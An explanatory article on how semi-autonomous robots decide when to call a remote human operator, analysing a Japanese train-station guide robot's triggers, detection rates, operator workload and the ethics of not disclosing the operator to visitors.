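# When a semi-autonomous robot should call a human operator, and how well such calls work in public places

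## What an operator request is and how it is judged

A semi-autonomous robot acts alone most of the time and relies on a human operator for the rest. These robots guide visitors, deliver parcels, stock shelves and carry taxi passengers. The operator is usually somewhere else, often with other work to do, and needs a way to know that a robot is in trouble. An operator request is a signal the robot sends to ask the operator for help.

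*Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station*, by Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues, describes how a guide robot at a Japanese railway station requests an operator. The robot, a humanoid 120 cm tall, rolls up to a traveller, greets her and asks where she is going. If she says nothing or the speech recogniser fails to recognise her words, the robot asks again while a window on an operator's screen turns red. When the traveller answers that she wants the bus stop, the operator hears her through the robot's microphone and picks the matching behaviour from a menu. The robot then points to the exit and gives the directions.

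### Who notices the trouble

A robot and a distant person can divide the work in four broad ways. Under full remote control, the person controls every movement. Under constant supervision, the robot moves by itself while the person watches and steps in when something looks wrong. With operator requests, the robot also moves by itself, but nobody has to watch it because it detects problems and calls the person. Under full autonomy, the robot works without the person.

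Older schemes make finer distinctions. Sheridan and Verplank's scale, summarised in *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, has ten levels of autonomy, from a machine that only obeys to one that makes every decision. The scale ranks how much the machine decides, but for operator requests it matters more who notices the problem, because that determines whether someone must keep watching a screen. Operators seem to care about this too. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2025), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. Most of them, especially the novices, would have preferred the robot to ask for help explicitly.

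Once the robot has called, the operator can help in two ways. In a handoff, control passes from the robot to the operator and later back. In an advice request, the operator answers a question and the robot keeps control. The magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that has to make a passing manoeuvre. A remote person can work the steering and brakes over a wireless link, or can send instructions that the vehicle carries out itself. The British standards body BSI (2023) reserves the term "remote assistance" for information and advice, and excludes driving and any urgent safety intervention. People in the industry confuse the two often enough that AVSC, a vehicle-safety consortium, wrote guidance partly to clarify the difference. An operator who steers needs a live picture and a fast connection throughout, whereas one who answers a question can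 usually tolerate a second or two of lag. The station robot used handoffs, in which the operator chose its behaviours from the call until the conversation was over.

### The Wizard of Oz method

Researchers have long used hidden people to speak through robots. In a Wizard of Oz study, one or more people stand in for abilities that the machine does not yet have, without the participants' knowledge. *Laying Down the Yellow Brick Road* (2017) describes a typical arrangement, in which one "wizard" handles the dialogue and another drives the robot, because a single wizard had struggled to do both in earlier trials. The method is cheap and lets researchers watch how people treat a machine before anyone has built it.

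The Wizard-of-Oz method was originally meant to be temporary. Developers were to use the data from each round to replace part of the wizard's work with code, check that performance held up, and repeat until no wizard remained. *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026) criticizes human-robot interaction researchers for largely losing sight of that aim. Maure and Bruno (2025), in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, report two more fundamental objections, that many researchers see such studies as two humans interacting through a robot, and that the method requires the operator to deceive the participant.

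With operator requests, the robot runs alone until its own software detects a problem, whereas a wizard controls the robot from the start and decides when to act. Researchers can therefore measure how well the software detects problems, which they cannot do in a Wizard of Oz study. Shiomi and colleagues also did not plan to remove the operator soon. They automated movement, gesture and routine exchanges, and expected people to keep handling most of the language. The deception objection still applies in part, because they did not tell visitors that there was an operator.

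### From detection to the return of control

A request has five steps and can go wrong at any of them: the robot detects a problem, it alerts the operator, the operator works out what is going on, the operator acts, and the robot takes back control.

Failures of detection are the hardest to see, because the robot doesn't call. The station robot called an operator when its recogniser caught no speech or rejected what it caught, but when the recogniser confidently picked the wrong words, the robot gave mistaken directions instead. Detection also depends on the sensors. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) produced failures with known causes in a simulated robot arm and tested how well software could name the cause. When an object slipped from the gripper, software using force readings identified the cause with an accuracy of 0.99, while no method using camera images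 got above 0.55. They also tried six vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in text. One stated a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every dropped object, and another stated 100 even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. These were fairly small open models, and larger ones may do better.

The operator then has to notice the alert. In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) had eight volunteers use a handheld computer to drive a wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory. A small indicator blinked whenever the robot had a question. Some drivers were too absorbed to see it and missed questions that expired. Others saw the blinking and ignored it. The robot's battery voltage fluctuated as it turned, so it repeatedly asked about low power, and one driver compared the questions to spam. A fallback is what the robot does when no operator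 answers in time. In the laboratory, the fallback for serious problems was to stand still until the driver replied.

An operator who does respond joins a situation partway through. In a study by Fong and colleagues, the robot sent the question "Can I drive through?" with a picture from its forward camera. The researchers had assumed the picture would be enough, but one volunteer could not tell from it which gap the robot meant. They suggested marking the obstacle or the intended route on the image. The station robot addressed the same problem by repeating its question to the traveller as it called, which gave her a reason to repeat her destination while the operator was listening.

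*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) notes that a remote operator cannot pick a cable up off the floor or handle an object too large for the robot's gripper. The robot then needs help from someone beside it. An operator may also answer just to avoid further requests. When the laboratory robot asked for a new temperature limit, one volunteer set it very high so that the robot would not bother her again. A robot can also misunderstand a good answer. Pathak and Krishna replaced scripted replies that named the cause with remarks a bystander might make, such as that the object "kept sliding right out of the fingers". The accuracy of one model's final diagnosis fell from 0.79 to 0.54 and another's from 0.77 to 0.48, while two others stayed about the same.

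The last step, returning control to the robot, deserves more attention than it gets. At the station, the robot regained control when the conversation ended. This rule is simple, but it keeps the operator occupied through parts that the robot might have managed. If the operator returns control early, however, the robot may resume in a worse place than before. In one of the simulated tunnels, novices and people with moderate experience sent the robot into a narrow passage because they did not foresee that it would cause trouble.

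### The measures

To score a request system, evaluators must first decide which situations needed an operator, and every later figure depends on that decision. One situation that counted at the station was a person looking at the robot in silence for ten seconds after it had spoken. The detection rate is the share of situations needing an operator in which the robot called. The rest are missed requests. A false request is a call made when no operator was needed, and the false-request rate is the share of situations needing no operator in which the robot called.

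A robot with a high detection rate can still make many useless calls. The invented figures below describe a robot that meets 100 situations, ten of which need an operator.

| | Robot calls | Robot does not call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator needed | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Operator not needed | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

The robot's detection rate is 90%, and it makes no call in 80% of the harmless situations. Yet two thirds of its calls (18 of 27) are unnecessary, because harmless situations are nine times as common as those that need help. If 50 of the 100 situations needed help and both rates stayed the same, only 10 of its 55 calls would be unnecessary. The detection rate means little without the number of false requests, because a robot that called every time would have a perfect detection rate.

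Even a justified call may not help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an alert as successful only if a person stepped in and the robot then made measurable progress. They also timed recovery, from the alert until the robot was exploring effectively again, which depends on both the operator's reaction time and the quality of the help. Delay in the narrower sense is the time between help becoming necessary and the robot calling for it. Shiomi and colleagues counted calls made within 10 seconds, within 20 seconds and before the person left. A system can do poorly at the 10-second cutoff but still make most of its calls before the person leaves.

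Operator workload is the demand on the operator, part of which can be measured as time. Operator time share is the fraction of a stated period during which a person controls the robot. The period must be stated because it greatly affects the result. The station operator was in control for 25% of the whole trial but 57% of the time that the robot spent with people. The first figure is lower because it includes time when the robot was idle. The number of calls also matters, since twenty short interruptions can wear a person down more than one long one. Researchers often measure how the work feels with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Operators normally fill it in after a session, so the score also reflects anything else they were doing. Time share and workload together limit fan-out,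 the number of robots that one operator can serve.

Task success means that the robot did its job, such as giving a traveller correct directions or delivering a parcel. It rises almost automatically when the operator does more, so it is a poor measure of the request system unless it is reported with the operator's time.

### When a call is worth its cost

A robot should call when the expected loss from carrying on exceeds the expected loss after calling plus the loss caused by the call itself. Research on "learning to defer", in which a program decides which cases to pass to an expert, uses nearly the same rule. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) defines the system's loss as the program's loss when the program decides and the expert's loss when it defers.

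Pathak and Krishna quantify this for a robot arm that has just failed and has to choose a repair. They assign a penalty of 1 unit to the right repair, 11 to a wrong one (including 10 for undoing the damage and starting again), and 3 to asking a person. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and a wrong one 5%. After a useless answer, the robot uses its own diagnosis.

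Suppose that this diagnosis is right 40% of the time. Acting on it then has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 11 = 7.0 units. Asking has an expected loss of 5.4 units, made up of 3 for the question, 0.8 for the cases in which the person is right, 1.05 for useless answers (15% of 7.0) and 0.55 for wrong ones, so the robot should ask. If the diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the expected loss is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so the robot should act. For a robot with accuracy p, the expected loss is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking. The two are equal at about p = 0.59, below which the robot should ask.

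Now let the operator be slow, so that the wait adds 2 units. Or let the operator answer promptly but know less, and be right 40% of the time, useless 50% and wrong 10%. (Both variations are invented, with the other costs left alone.)

| Operator | Cost of acting, p = 0.4 | Cost of asking, p = 0.4 | Ask if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and usually right | 7.0 | 5.4 | 0.59 |
| Slow, usually right | 7.0 | 7.4 | 0.35 |
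| Prompt, often unhelpful | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.20 |

The robot is equally bad at the task in all three rows, but in two of them it should not call. Slow help is a realistic worry in a public place, where people who get tired of waiting walk off. Unhelpful answers are a realistic worry too. In the tunnel study, the robot did not cover a significantly larger area after a novice stepped in than it did alone, and some novices made things worse. The novices were about as confident in their decisions as the experienced operators. The study had only five experienced operators and allowed one intervention per run, so it cannot show how people improve with practice, but it is evidence against assuming that a human's answer is always worth having.

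However, the robot has more reason to ask when a wrong repair would do more harm. If the extra penalty for a wrong repair rises from 10 units to 100 and the first operator is on duty, the robot should ask unless its diagnosis is right at least 91% of the time. The robot may also be able to check its own sensors instead of asking a person. In the robot-arm study, when each question carried a penalty of 6 units or more, four of the six models did best by checking the arm's force readings, which carried a penalty of half a unit.

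All of this assumes an accurate estimate of p, and the robot's stated confidence is a poor one. One of the models was told to ask whenever its chance of being right fell below the threshold. It kept rating that chance at 100% and asked in only 11% of cases, although its actual accuracy on dropped objects was about a third. Pathak and Krishna recommend estimating p from the robot's measured record on earlier failures.

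## The train station robot: how it decided to call

The guide robot at the railway station called the operator whenever one of a few fixed conditions held, rather than making the kind of calculation described above. Its developers had written each condition by hand. They first reported the system in a conference paper, *A semi-autonomous communication robot* (2008), and Shiomi and colleagues described it more fully in a journal in 2011. Most of them worked at ATR, a research institute in Kyoto. They ran the robot for six days at a terminal station on a commuter line, in front of a stairway leading down from the platform.

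### The robot and its sensors

The robot is a Robovie, a 40 kg humanoid with a head, two arms and a wheeled base. It runs for an hour on one charge. Many of its sensors were in the station rather than on its body. ATR's *Network Robot System Technology* explains this arrangement by noting that a lone robot has to do all the seeing, hearing, talking and thinking, which is often too much for it.

To locate people, the researchers covered a 4-by-8-metre area of the floor with 128 pressure-sensitive units, each half a metre square and divided into 25 cells. Five times a second, each cell registered whether anything was pressing on it. A program that modelled people as walking on two feet then estimated where each person stood, with an average error of less than 21 cm. Floor sensors suit a crowded station because they can still detect people who block one another from a camera's view. The robot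 used the positions to approach people and aim its pointing gestures. It also used the floor sensors to correct its estimate of its own position, which drifted whenever its wheels slipped.

The robot raised its volume when a sound-level meter measured station noise above 70 decibels and lowered it when the noise fell below 65. Six ceiling cameras supplied pictures, mainly for the operator.

Speech recognition was the robot's weak point. A directional microphone on the robot sent sound to a separate computer, which suppressed background noise and then ran two recognisers in parallel, one for adults and one for children. Their shared dictionary held only about 100 words, including place names and greetings, and a simple grammar fixed how the words could combine. In an example from Shiomi and colleagues, the recogniser was prepared for "Would you tell me the route to Kyoto?" but had trouble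 with "Tell me how to go to Kyoto", because the phrasing was different. It also had trouble if the traveller replaced "Kyoto" with "Osaka" in the first sentence, because Osaka was not in the dictionary.

The developers had some reason to expect better speech recognition. Ishi, Matsuda and colleagues (2008), in *A Robust Speech Recognition System for Communication Robots in Noisy Environments*, had measured a word accuracy of 73% for adults speaking to a robot in a real noisy place. At the station, the recogniser got the meaning right in only about a fifth of the sentences it detected. The two figures measure slightly different things, but that doesn't explain such a large drop.

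### Three layers, with a person in the third

Shiomi and colleagues organised the system in three layers, an idea they took from the psychologist Donald Norman. He distinguishes between involuntary reactions, trained routines such as walking or driving, and conscious thought.

The robot's bottom layer, which its developers call reactive, handles reflexes. The robot moves its eyes when touched, which makes it look more alive, and stops when its bumper hits something or a motor is overloaded. The developers kept these reflexes simple so that they would work anywhere and never need updating.

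The behavioural layer, above it, runs the routine parts of a conversation. It is made up of small programs called situated modules, each of which handles one situation, such as greeting a person or offering directions. A module pairs a robot action with a check on how the person reacts. Because each module covers so little, a developer can write one without thinking about the rest of the conversation. The design comes from the original Robovie, which Ishiguro, Ono and colleagues built around a network of such modules (*Robovie*, 2001).

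Episode rules link the modules by selecting the next behaviour based on which ones have just run and how they ended. For example, after the robot greets someone, a rule can have it offer directions. The station robot had 1,311 of these rules, which took it through six kinds of behaviour: approaching, greeting, small talk, play and local information, directions, and saying goodbye. With a child, it might propose a game of touch and keep playing as long as the child responded, before moving on to directions. If an adult asked the way, it could give directions straight away.

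The robot could direct people to 38 nearby places. Japanese has three sets of words for "this" and "that", and the right choice depends on where the speaker, the listener and the object are. The robot therefore chose its words and gestures based on the visitor's position on the floor. If the destination was out of sight, it pointed to something visible, such as the exit, and described the rest of the way.

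Human operators make up the third, reflective layer. The robot ran without this layer for part of the trial as a comparison. The design includes a person because the lower layers work only in situations the developers can foresee, and nobody can list in advance everything a traveller might say. Sakamoto, one of the station researchers, gives the same reason in a doctoral thesis, *A Study on Interaction Design for Humanoid Robots as a Communication Medium* (2008). Dialogue software of the time had great difficulty with natural conversation, so Sakamoto gave the conversation to a remote operator and automated everything else.

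The developers also belong to the reflective layer, since they supply new behaviours. Visitors kept asking the way to vending machines a few metres away in plain view. The team had not prepared directions to something so obvious, so they added them during the trial. Shiomi and colleagues expected software to take over more of the routine behaviour in this way, and hoped a few operators could eventually look after hundreds of robots.

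That hope depends on the operator being free to ignore a robot that is working well. The lower layers therefore have to detect when something is wrong. This is difficult because the same software that fails to interpret a conversation has to detect that failure. Shiomi and colleagues relied on indirect signs. They name six, three from individual parts of the robot and three from the sequence of its behaviours.

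### Reports from the robot's parts

A problem report from any sensor or motor could trigger a call to the operator. Shiomi and colleagues say little about what might trigger a false report, beyond noise in the touch sensors and errors in speech recognition.

A motor overload means a motor is meeting more resistance than it should. An arm may have caught on somebody's coat, or a suitcase may be blocking a wheel. The robot stops moving, which is the safe response, but it cannot tell what is in the way. The robot greets people by offering to shake hands, and a child who hangs on to its hand could overload the arm motor even though nothing is wrong.

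The robot also stops and calls when a touch sensor stays active for more than five seconds. Someone may be leaning on the robot or stuck against it, or the sensor may be faulty. The cause could also be harmless, since the robot offers hugs to children and a hug can last longer than five seconds.

The remaining report in this group comes from the speech recogniser, which detects phrases such as "I don't understand", "That's not right" and "That isn't what I asked". These are signs that the robot has misunderstood someone or given a poor answer. A mother correcting her child beside the robot might use the same words, and the recogniser might also mistake an unrelated remark for one of them. The bigger weakness is that the recogniser probably caused the problem, for example by mishearing a traveller's destination, and may mishear the complaint as well.

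### Patterns in the conversation

Complaints were rare. Shiomi and colleagues observed that people who got a wrong answer usually just left, so they wrote a second group of triggers that use the robot's record of its actions instead of complaints. Suspicious patterns in this record vary by service, so the researchers wrote these triggers only for giving directions.

The robot called if it had offered directions twice and registered no answer either time. This can happen when the speech recogniser fails, by missing or rejecting what the person said. It can also happen harmlessly, as Shiomi and colleagues point out, when a person does not want directions and says nothing. The robot records "no answer" in both cases. Faulty floor readings could also lead to a call, if they cause the robot to offer directions twice to someone who is not there.

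Most children at the station were nervous of the robot, and they often said nothing for more than ten seconds, even when their parents encouraged them. The researchers counted an operator as needed after ten seconds of silence, so a call about a silent child was correct by their definition, even though nothing had broken down. The operator could then do something useful, such as having the robot offer directions again. Under a stricter definition, in which the operator is needed only when the robot has misunderstood someone, the same call would be a false request.

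Another trigger fired when the robot had performed more than ten behaviours with a person without giving directions. Most conversations that went as expected reached directions sooner, so a long run without them suggested that something had gone wrong. For instance, a visitor might keep ignoring the offered handshake and tap the robot on the shoulder instead. But a child enjoying the games would also set off the trigger, even though under its rules the robot was supposed to keep playing as long as the child responded. The trigger was also slow, since ten behaviours with speech and gestures take time, and a traveller with a train to catch would be gone by then.

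The last trigger was three or more sets of directions in a row. Shiomi and colleagues suggest that a visitor who keeps asking may have received wrong directions each time, or may simply be enjoying herself. Enjoyment was a common cause at the station, where most visitors wanted to test what the robot could do and some asked it for directions more than three times.

All three patterns are easy to detect, because the software only has to count behaviours and check how they ended, without understanding what the visitor said. For the same reason, the count cannot show whether a visitor is frustrated or happy.

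### One visitor, from greeting to answer

Shiomi and colleagues use the traveller who wants the bus stop to show how the modules and rules work. The floor sensors detect her, and the approach module moves the robot towards her. One episode rule then starts the greeting, and another starts the offer of directions. The module ends with the same result, "no answer", whether she stays silent or the speech recogniser misses her reply.

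An episode rule then makes the robot repeat its offer, and at the same time the system calls the operator. Under the written rule, the system should call only after a second unanswered offer. In the example it calls one step earlier, and the paper does not explain the difference. When the traveller names the bus stop, the operator selects the module for that stop, and the robot gives the traveller directions.

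The operator only has to understand one sentence and make one choice from a menu. The robot's software supplies the wording, the gesture and the direction to point. This is much less work for the operator than steering a robot with a joystick.

The operator's screen had two windows. One listed the modules, including greetings, offers of directions, explanations of the destinations and goodbyes. The other showed a sphere that turned red when the robot called. The operator could also set the speed of the wheels, the position of each joint and the exact words the robot spoke, but rarely did, because entering these details took too long while someone was waiting. Pictures from the six ceiling cameras arrived by cable and sound from the robot arrived wirelessly, both without noticeable delay.

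The operator had more than two hours of training and was not supposed to follow a conversation until the sphere turned red. The researchers set this rule because stepping in early, which a real service might well let an operator do after a glance at the cameras, would have hidden the times the robot failed to ask for help. The rule also meant that the operator joined each conversation without having heard its start, which made the repeated question more useful.

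The operator kept control until the visitor had finished with the robot, so the robot never had to take over a conversation from the operator. Its episode rules could start again with the next person, from the approach and the greeting.

Shiomi and colleagues describe no fallback for a slow or absent operator, apart from the repeated offer. The robot sometimes stood waiting for the operator or the recogniser, and some visitors commented on the long waits. The researchers suggested filling these gaps with "etto", the Japanese equivalent of "well" or "um". This would make a short wait less awkward, but it would not help a traveller if the operator never responded.

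### The same visitor, misheard

The bus-stop example works because the recogniser returned nothing, and a wrong word would have led to a different result. *Robust Speech Recognition System for Communication Robots in Real Environments* (Ishi, Matsuda and colleagues, 2006), which Shiomi and colleagues cite for their recogniser, describes software that gives its best guess a confidence score and passes the guess to the dialogue software only if the score is above a threshold. The 2006 robot had a different microphone arrangement, but the station system also rejected results that fitted its speech model badly. A rejected guess counts as no answer and leads towards a call. The dialogue software treats an accepted guess as what the visitor said, even if it is wrong.

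Suppose, then, that the traveller asks for the bus stop and the recogniser returns "shopping mall" with a score above the threshold. The robot points the way to the mall, politely and with the correct gesture. None of the six triggers fires:

| Trigger | Situation after the wrong directions |
|---|---|
| Motor overload | The motors are running normally |
| Touch sensor active for over five seconds | Nobody is touching the robot |
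| Phrase such as "That's not right" | The visitor says nothing, or the recogniser misses the phrase |
| Two unanswered offers of directions | The robot has recorded an answer |
| More than ten behaviours without directions | The robot has just given directions |
| Three or more sets of directions in a row | The robot has given one |

A persistent traveller might still get help. If she objects aloud and the speech recogniser detects this, the robot calls an operator at once. If she keeps asking and the robot keeps mishearing her, it calls after the third set of wrong directions. But she may not know the directions are wrong until she has followed them out of the station, and by then the robot has recorded the conversation as normal.

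More triggers of the same kind would not solve this, because a wrong answer given with confidence leaves the same record as a right one. A higher confidence threshold would help, because the recogniser would reject some of the words it now mishears, and the existing rules would pass those cases to the operator. But it would also reject more words that it had heard correctly, so the robot would call more often about travellers it could have served alone. The threshold affects how often the robot calls, although it is part of the recogniser and not one of the six triggers. Shiomi and colleagues do not report trying different thresholds.

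The robot could also have checked its guess before pointing anywhere, by asking the traveller whether she wanted the shopping mall. Telling yes from no should be easier than telling 38 destinations apart, even in a noisy station, and a "no" would have been a clear reason to call. The bus-stop example includes no such check. Checking would have added a question to every conversation, even when the robot had heard correctly, and some visitors were already tired of waiting.

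## The train station robot: what the trial found

During the six days at the station, Shiomi and colleagues ran two versions of the robot. The autonomous version had only the two lower layers, and the semi-autonomous version could also call the operator. The researchers split the days into time slots and balanced the order of the versions, which should have kept either one from getting all the busy hours. The autonomous robot approached and interacted with 77 people and the semi-autonomous robot with 91. Most were commuters and students on their way out of the station, and at weekends families came specially to see the robot.

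### How many visitors got directions

A visitor counted as a success if the robot gave her at least one correct set of directions, even if it also gave her wrong ones. Nobody checked whether she reached the place. By this measure, the autonomous robot succeeded with 29.9% of its visitors (23 of 77) and the semi-autonomous robot with 68.1% (62 of 91).

The difference is 38 percentage points. Shiomi and colleagues give no margin of error, but it can be calculated from the counts. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), which here is √(0.299 × 0.701/77 + 0.681 × 0.319/91), or about 0.071. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 24 to 52 points. The formula assumes that visitors were independent of one another, but some came as families and others had watched earlier conversations. The true interval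 is therefore probably somewhat wider, though chance is still unlikely to explain a gap this large.

It is less clear who was counted in the totals of 77 and 91 visitors. Success is defined only for visitors who answered the robot's offer of directions or asked the way, but the percentages are out of everyone the robot interacted with, so someone who only wanted to shake its hand may count as a failure. The researchers also collected exactly 77 and 91 questionnaires, although they gave them to children only if the child understood what they were for. Either every visitor filled one in, which would be surprising in a railway station, or the researchers counted only the visitors who did. If they counted only those visitors, the totals leave out people who walked off annoyed, and both success rates are probably too high.

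Most of these people were curious about the robot and did not need directions. Fewer were looking for a bus stop or the shopping centre, and they thanked the robot and left. A correct answer about a vending machine in plain view scored the same as one about the bus stop.

This curiosity could have improved or worsened the results. Someone playing with a robot will put up with a long pause, which gives the operator time to take over, whereas a commuter may not. But someone testing a robot also says odder things to it than a traveller with a plain question, and this recogniser handled odd phrasing worst.

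Shiomi and colleagues did not test a version in which the operator controlled every conversation from the start. They left it out to minimise the operator's work, though they expected it would have guided more people. Without it, the 68% is hard to judge. Waiting until the robot detected trouble made almost no difference if a full-time operator would have guided 70% of visitors, but if the figure would have been 95%, waiting left more than a quarter of visitors without directions they would otherwise have received.

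### When the robot called

The researchers counted an operator as needed when a visitor looked at the robot in silence for ten seconds after it spoke, or asked it for directions twice. This happened 85 times.

| Time of the operator request | Situations | Share of the 85 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 seconds | 32 | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Between 10 and 20 seconds | 29 | 34.1% | 71.8% |
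| Later, but before the visitor left | 11 | 12.9% | 84.7% |
| Never | 13 | 15.3% | |

(The paper prints 72.9% for the 61 calls made within 20 seconds. Sixty-one of 85 is 71.8%, and 62 would give 72.9%, so one of the two printed numbers is a slip.)

The paper's abstract gives the detection rate as 84.7%. With only 85 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 91%. The bigger problem is that the rate includes every call made before the visitor left, even one made moments before. The robot called within the first ten seconds in little more than a third of the situations. A silent visitor's situation also counted only after she had been waiting for ten seconds. Shiomi and colleagues do not explain whether they timed the call from the start or the end of that silence. If they timed it from the end, a call "within 20 seconds" could come half a minute after the robot last spoke.

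The definition of "needed" came from watching visitors use the autonomous robot. They often repeated a question for more than 20 seconds while the robot did nothing. Observation is a sensible way to find real trouble, but the resulting definition overlaps with the robot's own triggers, since a visitor who stays silent will usually leave two offers of directions unanswered, which triggers a call. The figure therefore largely measures how reliably the robot reacted to signs its developers had already anticipated.

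The definition also leaves out the most serious kind of failure. A traveller whom the robot sends to the shopping mall instead of the bus stop leaves after one answer, so she neither stands in silence for ten seconds nor asks twice. She therefore doesn't count as needing an operator, and the robot's failure to call one doesn't count as a missed request. If the researchers had counted every visitor whom the robot misunderstood, the detection rate would almost certainly have been lower.

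The robot called an operator in 23 of the 490 situations that did not need one, a low false-request rate of 4.7%. But the 490 situations appear to include every time the floor had been empty for more than three seconds. With only 91 visitors and 85 situations that needed help, most of the 490 were probably moments when nobody was there and a false request was easy to avoid. It would be more useful to a station manager to know how often the robot called about a visitor who was getting on fine, but that rate can't be calculated from the published counts.

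The proportion of false calls matters more to the operator. If each situation led to no more than one call, the robot made 95 calls (72 justified and 23 false), so about a quarter were false. That is probably tolerable for someone with no other work to do.

### How much of the operator's time it took

The semi-autonomous robot ran for 45,900 seconds, or 12 hours and 45 minutes.

| | Seconds | Share of the whole trial | Share of the time with visitors |
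|---|---|---|---|
| No visitor | 25,822 | 56% | |
| Robot alone with a visitor | 8,551 | 19% | 43% |
| Operator in control | 11,527 | 25% | 57% |

The 25% that Shiomi and colleagues report in their abstract depends heavily on how busy the station was. With the same robot and the same visitor behavior, the operator's share would be 46% at a station where the robot had company for 80% of the day instead of 44%, and 11% at one where it had company for 20%. The 57% is the better measure of how much the robot depended on a person.

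The average conversation lasted 3 minutes and 41 seconds per visitor, and the operator controlled the robot for just over two minutes of it. Two minutes is a long time for picking a destination from a menu. Part of the reason must be that the operator kept control until the visitor had finished, even if the visitor already had directions and stayed only to play.

The robot needed an operator in 85 situations among 91 visitors, or nearly once per visitor. A much simpler rule would have been to hand every visitor to the operator at the greeting. That would have meant 91 handoffs, about as many as the robot's 95 calls, and the operator would have been in control for all 20,078 seconds of interaction, or 44% of the trial. Compared with this rule, the robot's calls saved 8,551 seconds (2 hours and 23 minutes) of operator time. However, some visitors probably failed to get directions that they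 would have got if a person had been listening from the start.

The saved time was also useful only if the operator could use it for something else. An operator had to be on duty for the full 12 hours and 45 minutes, and a call came about every eight minutes on average. The researchers did not give the operator a workload questionnaire such as NASA-TLX, so there is no record of how tiring the work was. They acknowledge that testing with one operator, one robot and one station limits how far the results apply elsewhere.

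### Why a third of the visitors still got no directions

The semi-autonomous robot failed with 29 of its 91 visitors. According to Shiomi and colleagues, most of these left before the operator took control. The robot missed only 13 of the 85 situations, so even if every missed request lost a visitor, another 16 failures had a different cause. Late calls may well explain some of them. The table above counts late calls as detections, but they don't help a traveller who has already turned away.

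The other cause was misheard words, which led the robot to give wrong directions without calling the operator. The recogniser detected 1,571 sentences over the six days and got the meaning of 334 right, or 21.3%. It understood an even smaller share of everything people said, because the count leaves out speech too quiet to detect. In the laboratory, the same software had got more than 90% of words right with 70 decibels of background noise. The station was usually no louder, at 65 to 70 decibels, so average loudness cannot explain the drop. But the noise at the station came and went, some people spoke too softly, and children shouted.

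Many visitors also used words or phrasings that the software was not built to recognise. When the researchers went through the recordings, they found that only 51.3% of utterances fitted the recogniser's dictionary and grammar. Even with perfect hearing, then, it would have understood about half of what people said. If the same proportion holds for the 1,571 detected sentences, about 806 of them fitted, and the 334 correct ones make up 41% of those. So the recogniser lost roughly half of the speech because of its small vocabulary and rigid grammar, and more than half of the rest for other reasons, of which sound quality was probably the main one. (This assumes that it rarely got a sentence right that did not fit.)

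The autonomous robot guided 30% of its visitors, although its recogniser was right only 21% of the time. The first figure could be higher than the second because a visitor could try several times and needed to succeed only once.

### What visitors thought, and what they did not know

After the conversation, visitors rated the robot from 1 to 7 on four points: how well they understood its explanations, how well it understood them, how natural its behaviour was, and how safe it seemed. They rated the semi-autonomous robot significantly higher on the first three (p < 0.01). Safety ratings did not differ significantly, which makes sense because the same reflexes stopped the robot in both versions and it never collided with anyone, even with more than 15 people around it.

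The autonomous robot scored around the middle of the scale on everything. Shiomi and colleagues take this to mean that visitors basically accepted it. That is a generous reading, because even people who had chosen to stop and talk to a robot, many of them for fun, gave it only middling marks. The difference between the two versions' scores is better evidence than either version's scores alone.

The semi-autonomous version's higher score for understanding is awkward because a human operator did much of the understanding. Posters in the station told visitors about the video and sound recording, which the station authorities had permitted, but the researchers did not mention the operator.

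They defend this with an earlier experiment by Yamaoka and colleagues, in which two thirds of participants felt that they were interacting with the robot itself even after learning that a person was operating it. Knowing this did not affect how much they enjoyed the conversation, but it did affect how intelligent they thought the robot was. Shiomi and colleagues conclude that disclosure would not have changed the interactions at the station dramatically. They add that visitors must know about the operator if a service handles personal information, and that giving directions raised no such problem.

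This is a reasonable answer to the scientific worry that secrecy distorted the results, but it does not address the ethical worry. A visitor who thinks she is talking to a machine may say things she would not say to a stranger, and many of this robot's visitors were children. If disclosure makes so little difference to how people behave, the researchers could have mentioned the operator on the posters without changing visitors' behaviour much. Yamaoka's participants judged the robot's intelligence differently when they knew about the operator, so the station visitors might also have rated their robot's understanding differently had they known.

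Some later trials have required more explicit consent, though to data processing and not to the presence of an operator. *When to Say "Hi"* (2025) describes a 2024 trial at the Deutsches Museum in Bonn, where visitors had to press a red buzzer to consent before entering the robot's interaction area. Until somebody pressed it, the robot stayed idle and reminded people of the agreement. A buzzer works well for a robot with a fixed spot near a museum entrance, but it would suit the station robot less well because that robot rolled up to people and spoke first. *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots* (2025) reports a February 2025 test of robots giving directions in an Osaka shopping mall, which used a notice board to tell visitors about the experiment and the filming. A notice board requires no action from visitors, but they can easily walk past without reading it.

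### Speech recognition since the trial

Poor speech recognition remained a reason to use operators for some years. *Recommendation effects of a social robot for advertisement-use context* (Shiomi, Shinozawa and colleagues, 2013) describes a robot that gave out coupons in a shopping mall. A person partly controlled this robot too, because it could not reliably recognise speech there. Since then, there has been much more progress on one of the two causes of failure at the station than on the other.

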